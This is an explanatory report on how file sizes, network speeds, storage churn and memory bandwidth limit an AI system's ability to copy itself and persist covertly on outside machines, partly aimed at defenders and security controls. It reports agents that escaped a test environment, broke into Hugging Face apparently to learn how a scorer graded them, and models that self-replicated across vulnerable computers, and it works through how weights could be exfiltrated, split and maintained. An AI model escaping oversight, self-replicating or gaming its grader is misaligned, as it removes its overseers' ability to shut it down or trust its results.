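# Physical storage and compute limits on covert AI persistence

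## What would it mean for an AI system to persist covertly?

An AI system persists covertly when it continues to exist on machines whose owners do not know about it and have not agreed to it. In many AI risk scenarios, a model escapes its developer's control, moves to other people's computers and keeps running there after the developer has tried to shut it down. Some scenarios place it on a few powerful servers in a data centre, others on thousands of home computers, routers and television boxes.

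Whether an AI system would try to persist covertly depends on its training and goals. Its ability to do so depends largely on the size of its files and the disks, memory and network connections available to it, and many of these limits can be calculated with simple arithmetic. The same limits apply to a criminal who secretly installs a model on other people's computers, so they matter even to readers who think concerns about runaway AI are overblown.

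### What there is to copy

A large language model is, physically, a file of the numbers it learned in training, called weights or parameters. Whoever holds the file can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the output, while developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download.

The size of the file in bytes is the number of weights multiplied by their precision (the number of bits used to store each one), divided by eight. Ten billion weights at 16 bits each take up 20 gigabytes. Rounding every weight to 4 bits reduces that to 5 gigabytes but lowers the quality of the output. A trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits.

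Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The model processes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and normally generates them one at a time, with a separate pass through the weights for each. Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which reduces computation by using only a small fraction of the weights, the active parameters, for each token. All the weights must still be stored and accessible, because the next token may need a different fraction.

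A model alone only turns text into more text. To act on a computer, it needs a separate, much smaller program, usually called a scaffold. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical one. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of the kinds of action it can take. It then carries out the action the model writes back, adds the result to the text, and sends the model the updated text for the next step. A model and a scaffold together make an agent.

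The scaffold and the weights can sit on different machines. In those experiments, the scaffold reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models over the internet. Such an agent can appear on a stranger's computer as a small program, with no large file to move. But it stops working as soon as the company that serves the model cuts off its access. To keep running after its developer decides to switch it off, a system needs its weights somewhere the developer does not control.

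### Stored copies, running copies and growing populations

People who say that an AI has "copied itself" may mean any of three situations, and the physical demands of each are very different.

A stored copy is a set of weights that exists somewhere but is not running. It needs little besides disk space. Once the file has arrived, it uses no processor time and sends no traffic, but it also cannot earn money, answer a message or move to a safer disk. As with any leaked file, the danger is that a person or another program loads it later. Storing many copies does not preserve them for long. Suppose that devices drop out at random and that each stays available for ten days on average, a figure invented for illustration. The last of a hundred stored copies would disappear after about 52 days, and the last of a thousand after about 75. For the copies to last, something has to be running that replaces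 the lost ones, though an ordinary program could do this just as well as the model could.

A running copy consists of weights loaded on hardware that can produce output with them. A machine with ample disk space for a model may still be nearly useless for running it, because the processor has to read the active parameters again for every token. Speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from its own memory. For a copy that works on a single stream of text, bandwidth divided by the size of the active parameters gives a rough ceiling on tokens per second. If the active parameters take up 10 gigabytes and the memory delivers 50 gigabytes a second, the copy writes at most five tokens a second, and at that rate a 10,000-token task takes a little over half an hour. If the same weights have to be read from a disk at 2 gigabytes a second,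 the task takes about 14 hours.

The third situation is a population of running copies that grows faster than anyone removes them. This needs a steady supply of new machines, each able to run the model or at least a share of it. If each running copy starts *b* new ones per day, and a fraction *d* of the copies lose their machines per day, the population grows at a rate of *b* − *d* per day and an average copy leaves *b*/*d* successors. For example, if a copy starts one successor every five days and keeps its machine for ten, it leaves two successors, and the population doubles in about a week. If defenders cut the average stay to four days and nothing else changes, the population shrinks by about 5 per cent a day, falling from a thousand copies to one in about 140 days. Whether the population grows depends on whether *b*/*d* is above one, and hardly at all on the starting number. Even a ratio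 well above one lasts only until suitable machines run short.

The closest precedent for such a population is the botnet, a network of compromised devices under one controller. Botnets typically include poorly secured devices such as Android television boxes, smart appliances and security cameras, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), and their operators use them to send spam, spread malicious software or flood a target with bogus traffic. Botnets have constant churn, meaning that devices keep leaving and joining the network. Owners switch off, replace or repair their devices, so the operator has to keep finding more. Botnets show that one controller can hold a great many strangers' machines, but not that those machines could run a language model, since sending spam takes very little processing power.

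### From replication tests to the alarm of 2026

Discussions of the idea usually refer to a December 2023 paper by Kinniment and colleagues, most of whom worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They described an ability they called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, turn money or other resources into more computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, improve itself, and notice when a strategy is failing and try another.

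Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks meant to be easier than replicating in the wild. The tasks included setting up GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, on a rented cloud server, and writing a script to start the agent again whenever its machine restarted. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent, told to use a deceptive email to get a particular student's password, researched a different person with the same name. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate in the wild. They also cautioned that their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, and that caution remains more relevant than the scores.

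Their definition deliberately does not require a system to escape, so that the threshold would still be useful if the weights had already leaked or been stolen. This reason applies even more strongly to open-weight models, whose weights are public from the start. The definition does not require concealment either, so a system that openly earned money and rented servers would meet it. They worried about what such a system might do with "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies". That implies a growing or at least very large population, and every running copy needs compute.

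Euronews (2026) reported that by May 2026, models tested by Palisade Research, an American group, had broken into computers with deliberately planted security flaws, copied themselves there and used the new copies to attack other machines. The researchers said that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if working copies already existed elsewhere.

In July 2026, in an incident that nobody had staged, agents under test at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how an automated scorer graded their test.

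This is good evidence that agents enter outside systems, but it is much less informative about persistence. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all inference with the model chiefly responsible, a remedy that works only as long as nobody else holds the weights. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued that the public evidence was consistent with the agents having copied their weights out, but doubted that they had.

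The worry had reached the general press by September, when ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reported reactions to a warning by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. The story loosely defines "botnet" as a network of AI bots. The bots in a botnet are hijacked devices, and it is unclear whether those devices could hold an AI.

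Some of the experts in the story thought the summer's events were better evidence about people than about machines. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, called the security of the test environments "extremely lax", and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne attributed the Hugging Face break-in to negligence. These are fair points about blame and motive, but they don't affect the physical limits, since a system needs just as much memory whether it spreads on purpose or because somebody was careless.

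Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described in the same story how a system might move to outside hardware, so that "there's no one to turn you off". Aguirre said that either the system pays for its computing or the people who pay do not know that it is there. A system that rents a server gets data-centre hardware from a willing provider, and is limited by money and the provider's checks on customers. Only a system that hides on someone else's machine persists covertly in the full sense, and it is limited to that machine's spare capacity.

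An AI system could also persist covertly without leaving its developer's computers. According to Platformer, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote after the July incident that future agents might try to maintain a covert deployment inside the AI company itself. File sizes and network speeds would do little to prevent this, because the weights and processors are already there. The limits examined here apply to machines outside the developer's control.

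In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) suggested that small models might be months away from replicating across cheap household devices. Sceptics had objected to earlier replication experiments because of the size of language models. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help), and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly do it at present. The two positions could both be right, because the first is about models small enough for a television box and the second is about the largest models in existence.

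### Five things that have to go right

For a system to persist covertly on machines outside its developer's control, and to do anything there, five conditions have to hold.

1. The weights have to move. File size divided by network speed gives the time for each transfer, and every new machine that is to hold the whole model needs a transfer of its own. For an open-weight model the source can be a public download. The weights of a closed model first have to leave the developer's servers.
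2. The weights have to stay somewhere. That takes free disk space, on one device or across many, and a way to make good the losses as devices disappear.
3. The model has to run, which brings in the amount of memory, its bandwidth and the processor, along with the speed of the links between machines if several of them share the work.
4. The system has to hold its machines, or gain new ones at least as fast as it loses the old.
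5. Nobody who could put a stop to it may notice. An owner may see that a device has become slow or hot. Network operators keep telemetry, the records of traffic that show chiefly who sent how much to whom and when. Encryption conceals what a file contains, but the operator can still see that hundreds of gigabytes went by.

Easing one of these conditions tends to tighten another, so it would be a mistake to give each a probability and multiply. A smaller model is easier to move, store and run, but it is usually less capable, and so probably worse at finding and keeping new machines. Splitting a large model over many devices reduces the storage and memory each one needs, but it adds traffic between them and makes every copy vulnerable to devices dropping out. If a copy is spread over ten machines that each stay for ten days, it loses one machine a day on average. A slow transfer may attract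 less attention than a fast one, but it delays when the new copy can start working, which lowers the growth rate.

A failure at one stage is not always final. If the weights reach a disk on a machine too weak to run them, the stored copy remains, and someone with better hardware could still start it.

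## How large are current models, and how long do they take to move?

A model's file size follows from the number of its weights and their precision:

file size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Real file sizes are close to what this formula gives. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the public Hugging Face record for the Chinese company's open-weight model, lists 751.2 billion weights at 8 bits and 2.1 billion at 16 bits. The formula gives 755.4 gigabytes (GB) for these weights, and the repository takes up 755.7 GB.

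### File sizes in late 2026

The largest open-weight models now have between two and three trillion weights. *Kimi K3*, a model page from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits each. The formula gives a size of 1.4 terabytes (TB), but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the published files total 1.56 TB. Some excess is normal at low precision, because four-bit formats store a shared scaling factor with each small block of weights and developers often keep a few sensitive parts of a model at higher precision.

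Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)*, a comparison of large open-weight models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists it as also having 2.8 trillion parameters. At the same precision, its file would be about as big as Kimi K3's. Both models have 104 billion active parameters, but each file holds all 2.8 trillion.

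Alibaba's Qwen team says Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the file is 4.8 TB, about three times the size of Kimi K3's, although Kimi K3 has more weights. DeepSeek stores its weights more compactly. Its V4 Pro model has 1.7 trillion weights in 893 GB, according to Willison (2026) in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*. V4 Pro has more than twice as many weights as GLM-5.3, but its file is only 18 per cent larger. The smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash has 304 billion weights in 167 GB, according to Willison (2026) in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*.

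The models that people run on their own laptops are far smaller. Qwen's repository for Qwen3.5-9B, which has roughly nine billion weights, takes up 19.3 GB. A model with 30 billion weights would need 60 GB at 16 bits per weight and 15 GB at 4 bits.

| Model | Weights | Average bits per weight | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 16 | 4.8 TB (from the formula) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4.5 | 1.56 TB |
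| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August release | 1.7 trillion | 4.2 | 893 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 8 | 756 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July release | 304 billion | 4.4 | 167 GB |
| A 30-billion-weight model | 30 billion | 16 | 60 GB (from the formula) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 9 billion | 16 | 19.3 GB |
| A 30-billion-weight model | 30 billion | 4 | 15 GB (from the formula) |

GLM-5.3 exists in at least three sizes, and anyone who holds the weights can make it smaller still by rounding them further. At 16 bits it takes up about 1.5 TB, according to JANGQ-AI's *GLM-5.3-FP8*, and at 8 bits half of that. A version with most of its weights at 4 bits takes up about 399 GB. Its page, *GLM-5.3-W4A8*, gives the reduction as 704 GB to 372 GB, apparently in binary gigabytes, which are about 7 per cent larger than the decimal ones used here.

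Rounding to 4 bits seems to reduce performance surprisingly little. *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, compares the company's smaller version of Qwen3.8 with the original on six benchmarks. The score on one very hard exam fell from 41.4 to 40.6, and the other five scores rose slightly, presumably by chance. One of those five benchmarks tests agents on tasks in a computer terminal, which is closer to what a persisting system would have to do than answering exam questions. The file shrank by a factor of about 2.5, to roughly 1.9 TB, rather than by a factor of four, because NVIDIA left some parts of the model at 16 bits. The makers of both reduced versions ran their own tests, and neither set of results is much evidence about rounding below 4 bits. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in its later stages to work with 4-bit weights, so the small file is the original model rather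 than a reduced copy.

File size is also a poor guide to ability. On Artificial Analysis' index of general capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the large open-weight models with 341 points. But Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 180 billion weights, scores 320, two points more than the full Qwen3.8, which has thirteen times as many weights. At 4 bits per weight, the smaller model would take up about 90 GB.

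Using leaderboard results for more than 5,000 open models, Puri (2026) estimated in *Small models, big threats* that the model size needed for an average score of 35 per cent had fallen about tenfold in a year. The best model on that leaderboard scored only 52 per cent, and Puri concedes that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. It is hard to doubt that the size needed for a given ability is falling, but this rate may not apply to the abilities of the strongest models. If it did, an ability that needs a 2 TB file today would need a 200 GB file a year from now.

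### What is known about closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose how many weights their leading models have, and the estimates in circulation are weak. In a report on protecting model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) put the weights of GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, "in the terabytes", based on a podcast from June 2023.

The best open-weight models offer some guidance on the size of closed ones, since they trail them by months and already reach 2.8 trillion weights. Some closed models may well be larger, but the Qwen scores show that ability is a poor guide to size, so a range is safer than a single figure. A closed model with one trillion weights would take up 0.5 TB at 4 bits, while one with ten trillion would take up 20 TB at 16 bits, forty times as much.

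### Transfer times

File sizes are measured in bytes and network speeds in bits per second, so the time to move a file is eight times its size divided by the speed of the slowest link on the route. When one home sends a file to another, the slowest link is usually the sender's upload, which on many household connections is much slower than the download.

In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission defined fixed broadband as at least 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) for downloads and 20 Mbit/s for uploads. Actual connections vary widely on either side of these thresholds. Good fibre connections reach 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), or 1,000 Mbit/s, in both directions. Servers in data centres commonly have links of 10 Gbit/s or more.

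| File | 20 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 GB (30 billion weights at 4 bits) | 1.7 hours | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 119 GB (the files in Palisade's tests) | 13 hours | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 756 GB (GLM-5.3) | 3.5 days | 17 hours | 1.7 hours | 10 minutes |
| 1.56 TB (Kimi K3) | 7.2 days | 1.4 days | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |
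| 2 TB (a trillion weights at 16 bits) | 9.3 days | 1.9 days | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 4.8 TB (Qwen3.8) | 22 days | 4.4 days | 11 hours | 1.1 hours |

These times are lower limits, calculated as if the transfer could use the whole link continuously. In practice, a household also uses its connection for video calls and backups, and network protocols take up a few per cent of the capacity. On the fastest links, the disk may be the bottleneck. A disk that writes 2 GB a second needs about 17 minutes to store 2 TB, however fast the data arrives.

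An interrupted transfer does not have to restart from the beginning, because developers publish large models as many separate files. Most of the files in DeepSeek's V4 Pro are 13.9 GB, and each of those takes about an hour and a half to transfer at 20 Mbit/s. A device that goes offline every night can still receive a large model, though it will take longer.

Network speed hardly limits the movement of even the largest published models between data centres, but it severely limits movement between homes. Suppose that every running copy of Kimi K3 is in a home with an upload speed of 20 Mbit/s and does nothing but send the complete file to new machines. Each copy can finish one transfer every 7.2 days. If copies keep their machines for ten days on average, each produces about 1.4 new ones, and the population grows slowly. If the average falls below 7.2 days, the population shrinks, however many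 vulnerable machines there are. This estimate favours growth because it assumes that every transfer succeeds and every recipient can run the model.

The same home connection could upload 14 copies of a 15 GB model a day. Upload speed would then hardly limit growth, which would depend on how quickly the system could find and break into suitable machines.

A household's upload speed also matters much less if the new machine downloads the model from somewhere else. An open-weight model could come from a public repository or a single well-connected server. The new machine's download speed would then limit the transfer, and at 100 Mbit/s Kimi K3 would take a day and a half. An escaped closed model would have no public repository to use unless someone posted the weights. It would need its own fast server, which defenders could look for and shut down.

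### Outgoing bandwidth as a security control

For a closed model, the first transfer is out of the developer's own data centre, where links are fast. Without restrictions, transferring 2 TB at 10 Gbit/s would take under half an hour. Developers can slow this down by capping outbound traffic from the machines that store the weights.

RAND argued in 2024 that the size of model weights makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. It assumed that the strongest models' weights take up terabytes and would keep growing. A model's design, by contrast, is compact enough for an engineer to memorise and take away. RAND also noted that a developer cannot simply disconnect the machines that run these models, because customers expect online access to the models at any hour.

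Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They restrict how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is copying a model. Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and expected to lower the limits over time, until even an intruder who had taken over much of its other systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. It designed the controls mainly against criminals and other attackers without government backing, but an AI system copying its own weights would have to move a file of the same size.

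The more ordinary traffic such a limit has to let through, the less it delays an intruder. Text is compact, at about four bytes per token. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sends its customers a trillion tokens a day, or 4 TB, and sets its limit 10 per cent above that. A 2 TB file would take five days to pass through the spare 0.4 TB a day, which gives defenders time to notice. An intruder could go faster only by crowding out the customers, who would complain. If the company also sends out images and video, its limit has to be much higher, so the protection is weaker.

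Lower precision has eroded some of this advantage since RAND wrote. Models have grown as RAND expected. In *DeepSeek V4*, Willison (2026) thought that a model with 1.6 trillion weights was the largest with open weights as of April 2026. Within three months, Kimi K3 had exceeded it by more than a trillion weights. But files have grown more slowly than the number of weights because of 4-bit storage. In the invented example, the same model at 4 bits would take 30 hours to transfer out instead of five days. A developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest version of the model worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the file on its own servers.

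None of this helps once the weights are public. RAND says that securing particular copies then has no value, and it excluded such models from its report. It also noted that the weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked permanently. Developers of open-weight models give up control deliberately. Soon after Moonshot published Kimi K3, seven companies were selling access to it, according to Willison. Each needs the weights on servers that it owns or rents, which Moonshot's security does not protect. Z.ai's record for GLM-5.3 shows about 442,000 downloads. Many were probably partial or repeated, but even a small fraction would mean thousands of complete copies that Z.ai cannot recall.

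## Could a multi-terabyte model be kept in pieces on many devices?

A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 2 TB. Splitting it evenly among 100,000 devices would put 20 MB on each, about the size of a handful of phone photographs. Spare copies would take more space, but even twenty complete copies of the model would need only 400 MB per device.

Disk space is therefore not the limiting factor, and it wasn't twenty years ago either. Anderson and Fedak, in *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, examined about 330,000 computers that in February 2006 were volunteered to SETI@home, a project that searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. The machines had 36 GB free on average and 12,000 TB in all, enough for 6,000 copies of a 2 TB file. Their connections were much more of a constraint. At the average download speed of 289 kilobits per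 second, filling the free space on a typical machine would have taken more than eleven days.

Keeping the pieces is the harder problem, because devices take their pieces with them when they leave. Suppose each piece exists only once and devices stay for ten days on average, again an invented figure. The first piece disappears after about nine seconds, and nearly a tenth of the file is gone within a day. As with whole stored copies, something has to keep replacing what is lost, and every replacement uses bandwidth.

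### The cost of replacing what is lost

In the early 2000s, several research groups hoped to build reliable storage from ordinary people's computers, with the owners' consent. Blake and Rodrigues argued in *High Availability, Scalable Storage, Dynamic Peer Networks* (2003) that the limits of home internet connections would make such systems unworkable long before the disks filled up.

Their model has a fixed number of identical devices, with new ones joining as fast as old ones leave for good. Each new device downloads its share of the data. Whenever a device leaves, the others have to copy its share elsewhere. One device's stay therefore costs two transfers of its share:

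average traffic per device = 2 × data stored per device ÷ average length of stay

The data stored includes all spare copies, and any traffic from people reading the data is additional. Blake and Rodrigues chose assumptions that keep the estimate low. For example, they assume that devices leave independently, although a power cut can remove many at once.

In the main example, the network stores twenty times as much as the original data, and upkeep can use up to half of each connection's bandwidth. A million homes with cable modems could then maintain 1,000 TB of original data if each home took part continuously for a month. Each would hold 20 GB, of which only 1 GB was unique data. Many PCs of the time had at least that much idle disk space, so bandwidth limited how much the network could store.

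Real users were much less reliable. In April 2003, Blake and Rodrigues tracked 33,000 computers on Gnutella, a file-sharing network that people joined and left freely. Only about 5,000 were usually online. Keeping 1 TB available 99.9999 per cent of the time by storing whole copies looked "hopeless", even if the network waited before treating an unresponsive computer as gone. A more efficient form of redundancy cut traffic eightfold, to about 75 kbit/s per online computer, which they considered borderline feasible. Each computer would have stored only about 500 MB. Five dedicated PCs with good connections could have provided the same service.

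The "Pick Two" at the end of their paper's full title refers to high availability, a large amount of data and rapid turnover of devices. A network can combine all three only if it has enormous bandwidth.

### The same calculation with today's connections

This result is less reassuring for model weights, because a file of one or two terabytes is at the bottom of the range that Blake and Rodrigues considered, and home connections have become much faster. The American broadband threshold of 20 Mbit/s for uploads is about fifty times the 384 kbit/s that they gave as a generous estimate for 2005. Their Gnutella figure doubles to 150 kbit/s for 2 TB, less than 1 per cent of a 20 Mbit/s connection.

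With 100,000 devices that stay for ten days, upkeep takes even less bandwidth. A device storing 20 MB has to move 4 MB a day, and one storing 400 MB has to move 80 MB. With fewer devices, each has to move more data. If only 100 devices held the same twenty sets of pieces, each would store 400 GB and use over a third of a 20 Mbit/s connection around the clock. If they stayed for only three days, that connection would be too slow.

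Bandwidth therefore rules out small networks with rapid turnover, but not large ones. But the formula assumes that the number of devices stays constant, so a hidden network would have to replace the devices it loses. If each device stays for ten days, a network of 100,000 needs 10,000 new ones every day. Unlike a volunteer network, which people join on their own, a hidden system has to break into each machine, so in this example the supply of devices is a much tighter limit than the traffic.

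Later research also found savings that Blake and Rodrigues had not fully exploited. In *Efficient Replica Maintenance for Distributed Storage Systems*, Chun, Dabek and colleagues (2006) separated availability (data can be read promptly) from durability (data is not lost). Durability would probably be enough for hidden weights, since they would still exist during periods when nobody could read them. In a year of records from PlanetLab, a research network of 632 machines, Chun and colleagues counted 21,255 temporary failures but only 219 permanent losses of a disk's contents. A system that made new copies after every interruption would therefore do nearly a hundred times as much copying as necessary. In a simulation based on these records, their method kept 1 TB intact for the whole year, using 44 per cent more traffic than an ideal system that reacted only to permanent losses.

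If devices lose copies faster than the others can make new ones, Chun and colleagues write, "no replication policy can prevent objects from being lost". Extra copies help a network survive a burst of losses, but not a higher average rate of loss, because each extra copy also needs replacing. PlanetLab was far from this limit. Its disks kept their contents for 2.23 years on average, and in one worked example the network could recreate a disk's data nearly seven times as fast as disks failed. But these were mostly managed research machines, and strangers' home devices would probably be much less stable.

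Better encoding can reduce repair traffic only so far. *Repair rate lower bounds for distributed storage* (Luby, 2020) proves a minimum for any storage system whose devices fail at random. If a fraction β of the total capacity is spare, repairs have to read at least 1/(2β) bytes for every byte lost, or ten bytes when 5 per cent is spare. If devices stay for ten days, a tenth of the capacity vanishes every day, so repairs have to read about as much data each day as the whole network can hold. Strictly, the proof covers only the limit of very many devices and very little spare space. A network can avoid the heaviest repair traffic by using more disk space, which it has in abundance.

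### How long devices stay

All these requirements depend on how long devices stay in the network, and published measurements of lawful networks vary widely. Anderson and Fedak found that SETI@home computers took part for 91 days on average and that the project's software was running 81 per cent of the time.

File-sharing users were less steady. Bhagwan, Savage and Voelker's *Understanding Availability* found that half of the computers sampled on the Overnet network in January 2003 were online 30 per cent of the time or less. More than a fifth of the computers active on a given day were new, and others left at about the same rate. That implies an average stay of roughly five days, although probably many stayed only briefly and some much longer.

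*Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022), a study of a public network for storing and sharing files, reports that 87.6 per cent of sessions lasted less than eight hours and only 2.5 per cent lasted more than a day. It found that 1.4 per cent of members were reachable more than 90 per cent of the time. These figures understate the network's durability, because a device can return after a session ends. A laptop shut at night usually reconnects the next day with its files intact.

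Cryptocurrency networks are steadier. *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins* (2025) followed 15 of them from day to day, and in every one, more than 90 per cent of the computers active on a typical day were still active on the next. *How Bitcoin Forms Its Network* (2026) crawled the Bitcoin and Dogecoin networks daily and found turnover of about 5 per cent. But if a network lost a random 10 per cent of its computers every day, fewer than half of the original ones would remain after a week.

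Some of the measured turnover may not be real. Internet providers often give a computer a new address when it reconnects, and Bhagwan and colleagues found that tracking Overnet's computers by address would have made them look about a quarter as available as they were. The retention figures in *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins* are also based on addresses.

None of these networks closely matches a hidden one, because their members chose to take part and some had good reasons to stay online. Storj Labs, a company that pays people for storage space, says its network needs low churn and a strong incentive that favours long-lived, stable machines. A hidden system cannot offer such an incentive to owners who do not know it is there. But a router or security camera may stay switched on for years because nobody thinks about it. The measured lifetimes of botnet infections are a better guide than any of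 these lawful networks.

### Missing pieces and idle ones

Some pieces can be unavailable even when none is permanently lost, because devices go offline. Suppose 100,000 devices each hold one piece, with no spares, and each device is online 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are online at a given moment is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

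Spare copies help, but they protect a file for less time when it is split into pieces. If twenty machines each hold a whole copy and remain available for ten days on average, the last copy survives for about 36 days without repairs. If the same twenty copies are each cut into 100,000 pieces and scattered over devices that remain available just as long, all copies of at least one piece will probably be gone after about eight days. Other forms of redundancy can delay the loss, but without repairs they all fail eventually. Defenders can therefore destroy the file without finding every device, by stopping the program that replaces lost pieces and keeping it stopped for long enough.

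The effect of losing one piece depends on what was in it. A language model may tolerate a gap better than most files do, since 20 MB is only a hundred-thousandth of its weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the output might hardly change if the missing weights are ones that few tokens use. But some weights are used for every token, and model files also contain a short index of where each block of numbers begins. Damage to either could turn the output into nonsense or prevent the model from loading.

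Even a complete set of pieces is unusable while it is scattered, because 20 MB of a model's weights cannot produce useful output on its own. To use the model in the ordinary way, someone has to gather the pieces on a machine that can run it and has room for the whole file. Splitting the model therefore avoids the need for large storage only while the model is not in use. The machine's network speed also limits how soon the model can start.

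The alternative is to leave the pieces where they are and have the devices run the model together. This would be demanding for household machines. In *BOINC*, Anderson (2019) describes the software SETI@home used and warns that volunteer computing is less suited to work with extreme memory or storage requirements.

### Weights that are already public

Hidden storage adds little for open-weight models, because copies are already on public hubs and private disks around the world. Fortune (2026) cites Hugging Face figures of 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba says its Qwen models have more than 300,000 derivatives. As with GLM-5.3, many of these downloads were probably repeats, but a model needs only a few surviving copies, and the people storing these copies want to keep them.

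If a system built on an open-weight model lost every machine it was hiding on, someone could start the same model again from a public download. Removing the model from public download sites would make this harder, but would not delete copies on private disks. The public copies would lack anything particular to the lost system, such as its notes or changes to its weights from further training. Notes are tiny compared with a model, so the size of the weights does little to stop a system from keeping its notes.

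The storage question therefore matters mainly for stolen closed weights. Even for these, scattering pieces over 100,000 devices would be odd. Blake and Rodrigues asked why anyone would use many unreliable computers to do what a few reliable ones could. A 2 TB file fits on one ordinary hard drive, which a human thief could keep in a drawer without a network or repairs. An AI system acting without human help would need a connected machine, but a single server with enough free space could hold the file. Finding no giant network of infected devices would therefore be only weak evidence that the stolen weights were gone.

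## Could such a model be run on ordinary devices?

Running a model in place, with its pieces scattered across many devices, would suit a system that hides on household hardware. This would be extremely slow for a model of a terabyte or more, because hundreds of devices would have to take turns to produce each token. Many home computers can already run much smaller models on their own, which avoids this problem.

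### Two limits on speed

A language model is a stack of layers, each a large block of weights. The biggest models have around a hundred layers. To produce a token, the processor works through the first layer, passes the result to the second, and continues through the last. It then adds the new token to the text and starts again at the first layer.

Unlike a stored copy, a running one needs its active weights again for every token, so memory bandwidth sets the first limit for a copy that works on a single text:

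tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights in bytes

Real machines can come fairly close to the speed limit set by memory bandwidth. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, gives the example of a model that uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token. At 4 bits per weight, the laptop must read about 40 GB per token. The top MacBook Pro of late 2024 reads 546 GB a second from memory, which limits it to just under 14 tokens a second. The article puts the actual speed at 8 to 12. A mixture-of-experts model with 117 billion weights, only 5.1 billion of them active for each token, ran at 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop.

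When a computer has to read the weights from its disk, the disk's speed, rather than memory bandwidth, limits how fast the model can generate text. Kimi K3's active weights take up about 58 GB, so with a disk that reads 2 GB a second, the model would generate about two tokens a minute, or slightly more if some of the weights stayed in memory between tokens.

The second limit applies when several machines each hold some of the layers. No machine can start until it receives the result from the one before it, so:

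time per token ≥ number of hops × delay per hop

A hop is one transfer from a machine to the next, and the delay is the time a small message takes to arrive. The delay depends mainly on the distance and the equipment along the route, so a connection with more megabits per second does little to shorten it.

### A two-terabyte model on 500 devices

A 2 TB model would need 500 devices if each had 4 GB of memory to spare. With a delay of 50 milliseconds per hop, which is plausible for homes in different regions, each token would take at least 25 seconds. At that rate, a text of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 English words, would take 2.9 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that some models trained to reason at length write 20,000 tokens on average before they finish an answer. Such an answer would take almost six days.

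This calculation leaves out several things that would slow the network further, including the time needed to read the weights and do the calculations. If each device reads its memory at 50 GB a second, it needs 80 milliseconds to read 4 GB, so a model that used all its weights would take another 40 seconds per token. A model that used as small a share of its weights as Kimi K3 does would take only about 1.5 seconds more.

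The calculation also assumes that every device stays online. If devices stay in the network for ten days on average, a group of 500 loses one about every 29 minutes, or every 70 tokens. The work stops each time unless a spare device already holds the same weights and can take over, and spares add to the number of devices needed.

Other assumptions make the network look slower than it has to be, mainly that the devices take strict turns. If the model has 100 layers, each layer takes up 20 GB, which is too much for any one of these devices. The five devices that share a layer could work at the same time and then combine their results. The delay would then depend on the number of layers rather than the number of devices. With one exchange per layer, a token would take at least 5 seconds and the whole text about 14 hours, though the devices would probably need more than one exchange per layer.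 Engineers usually divide layers this way only among chips inside one server, where delays are thousands of times shorter.

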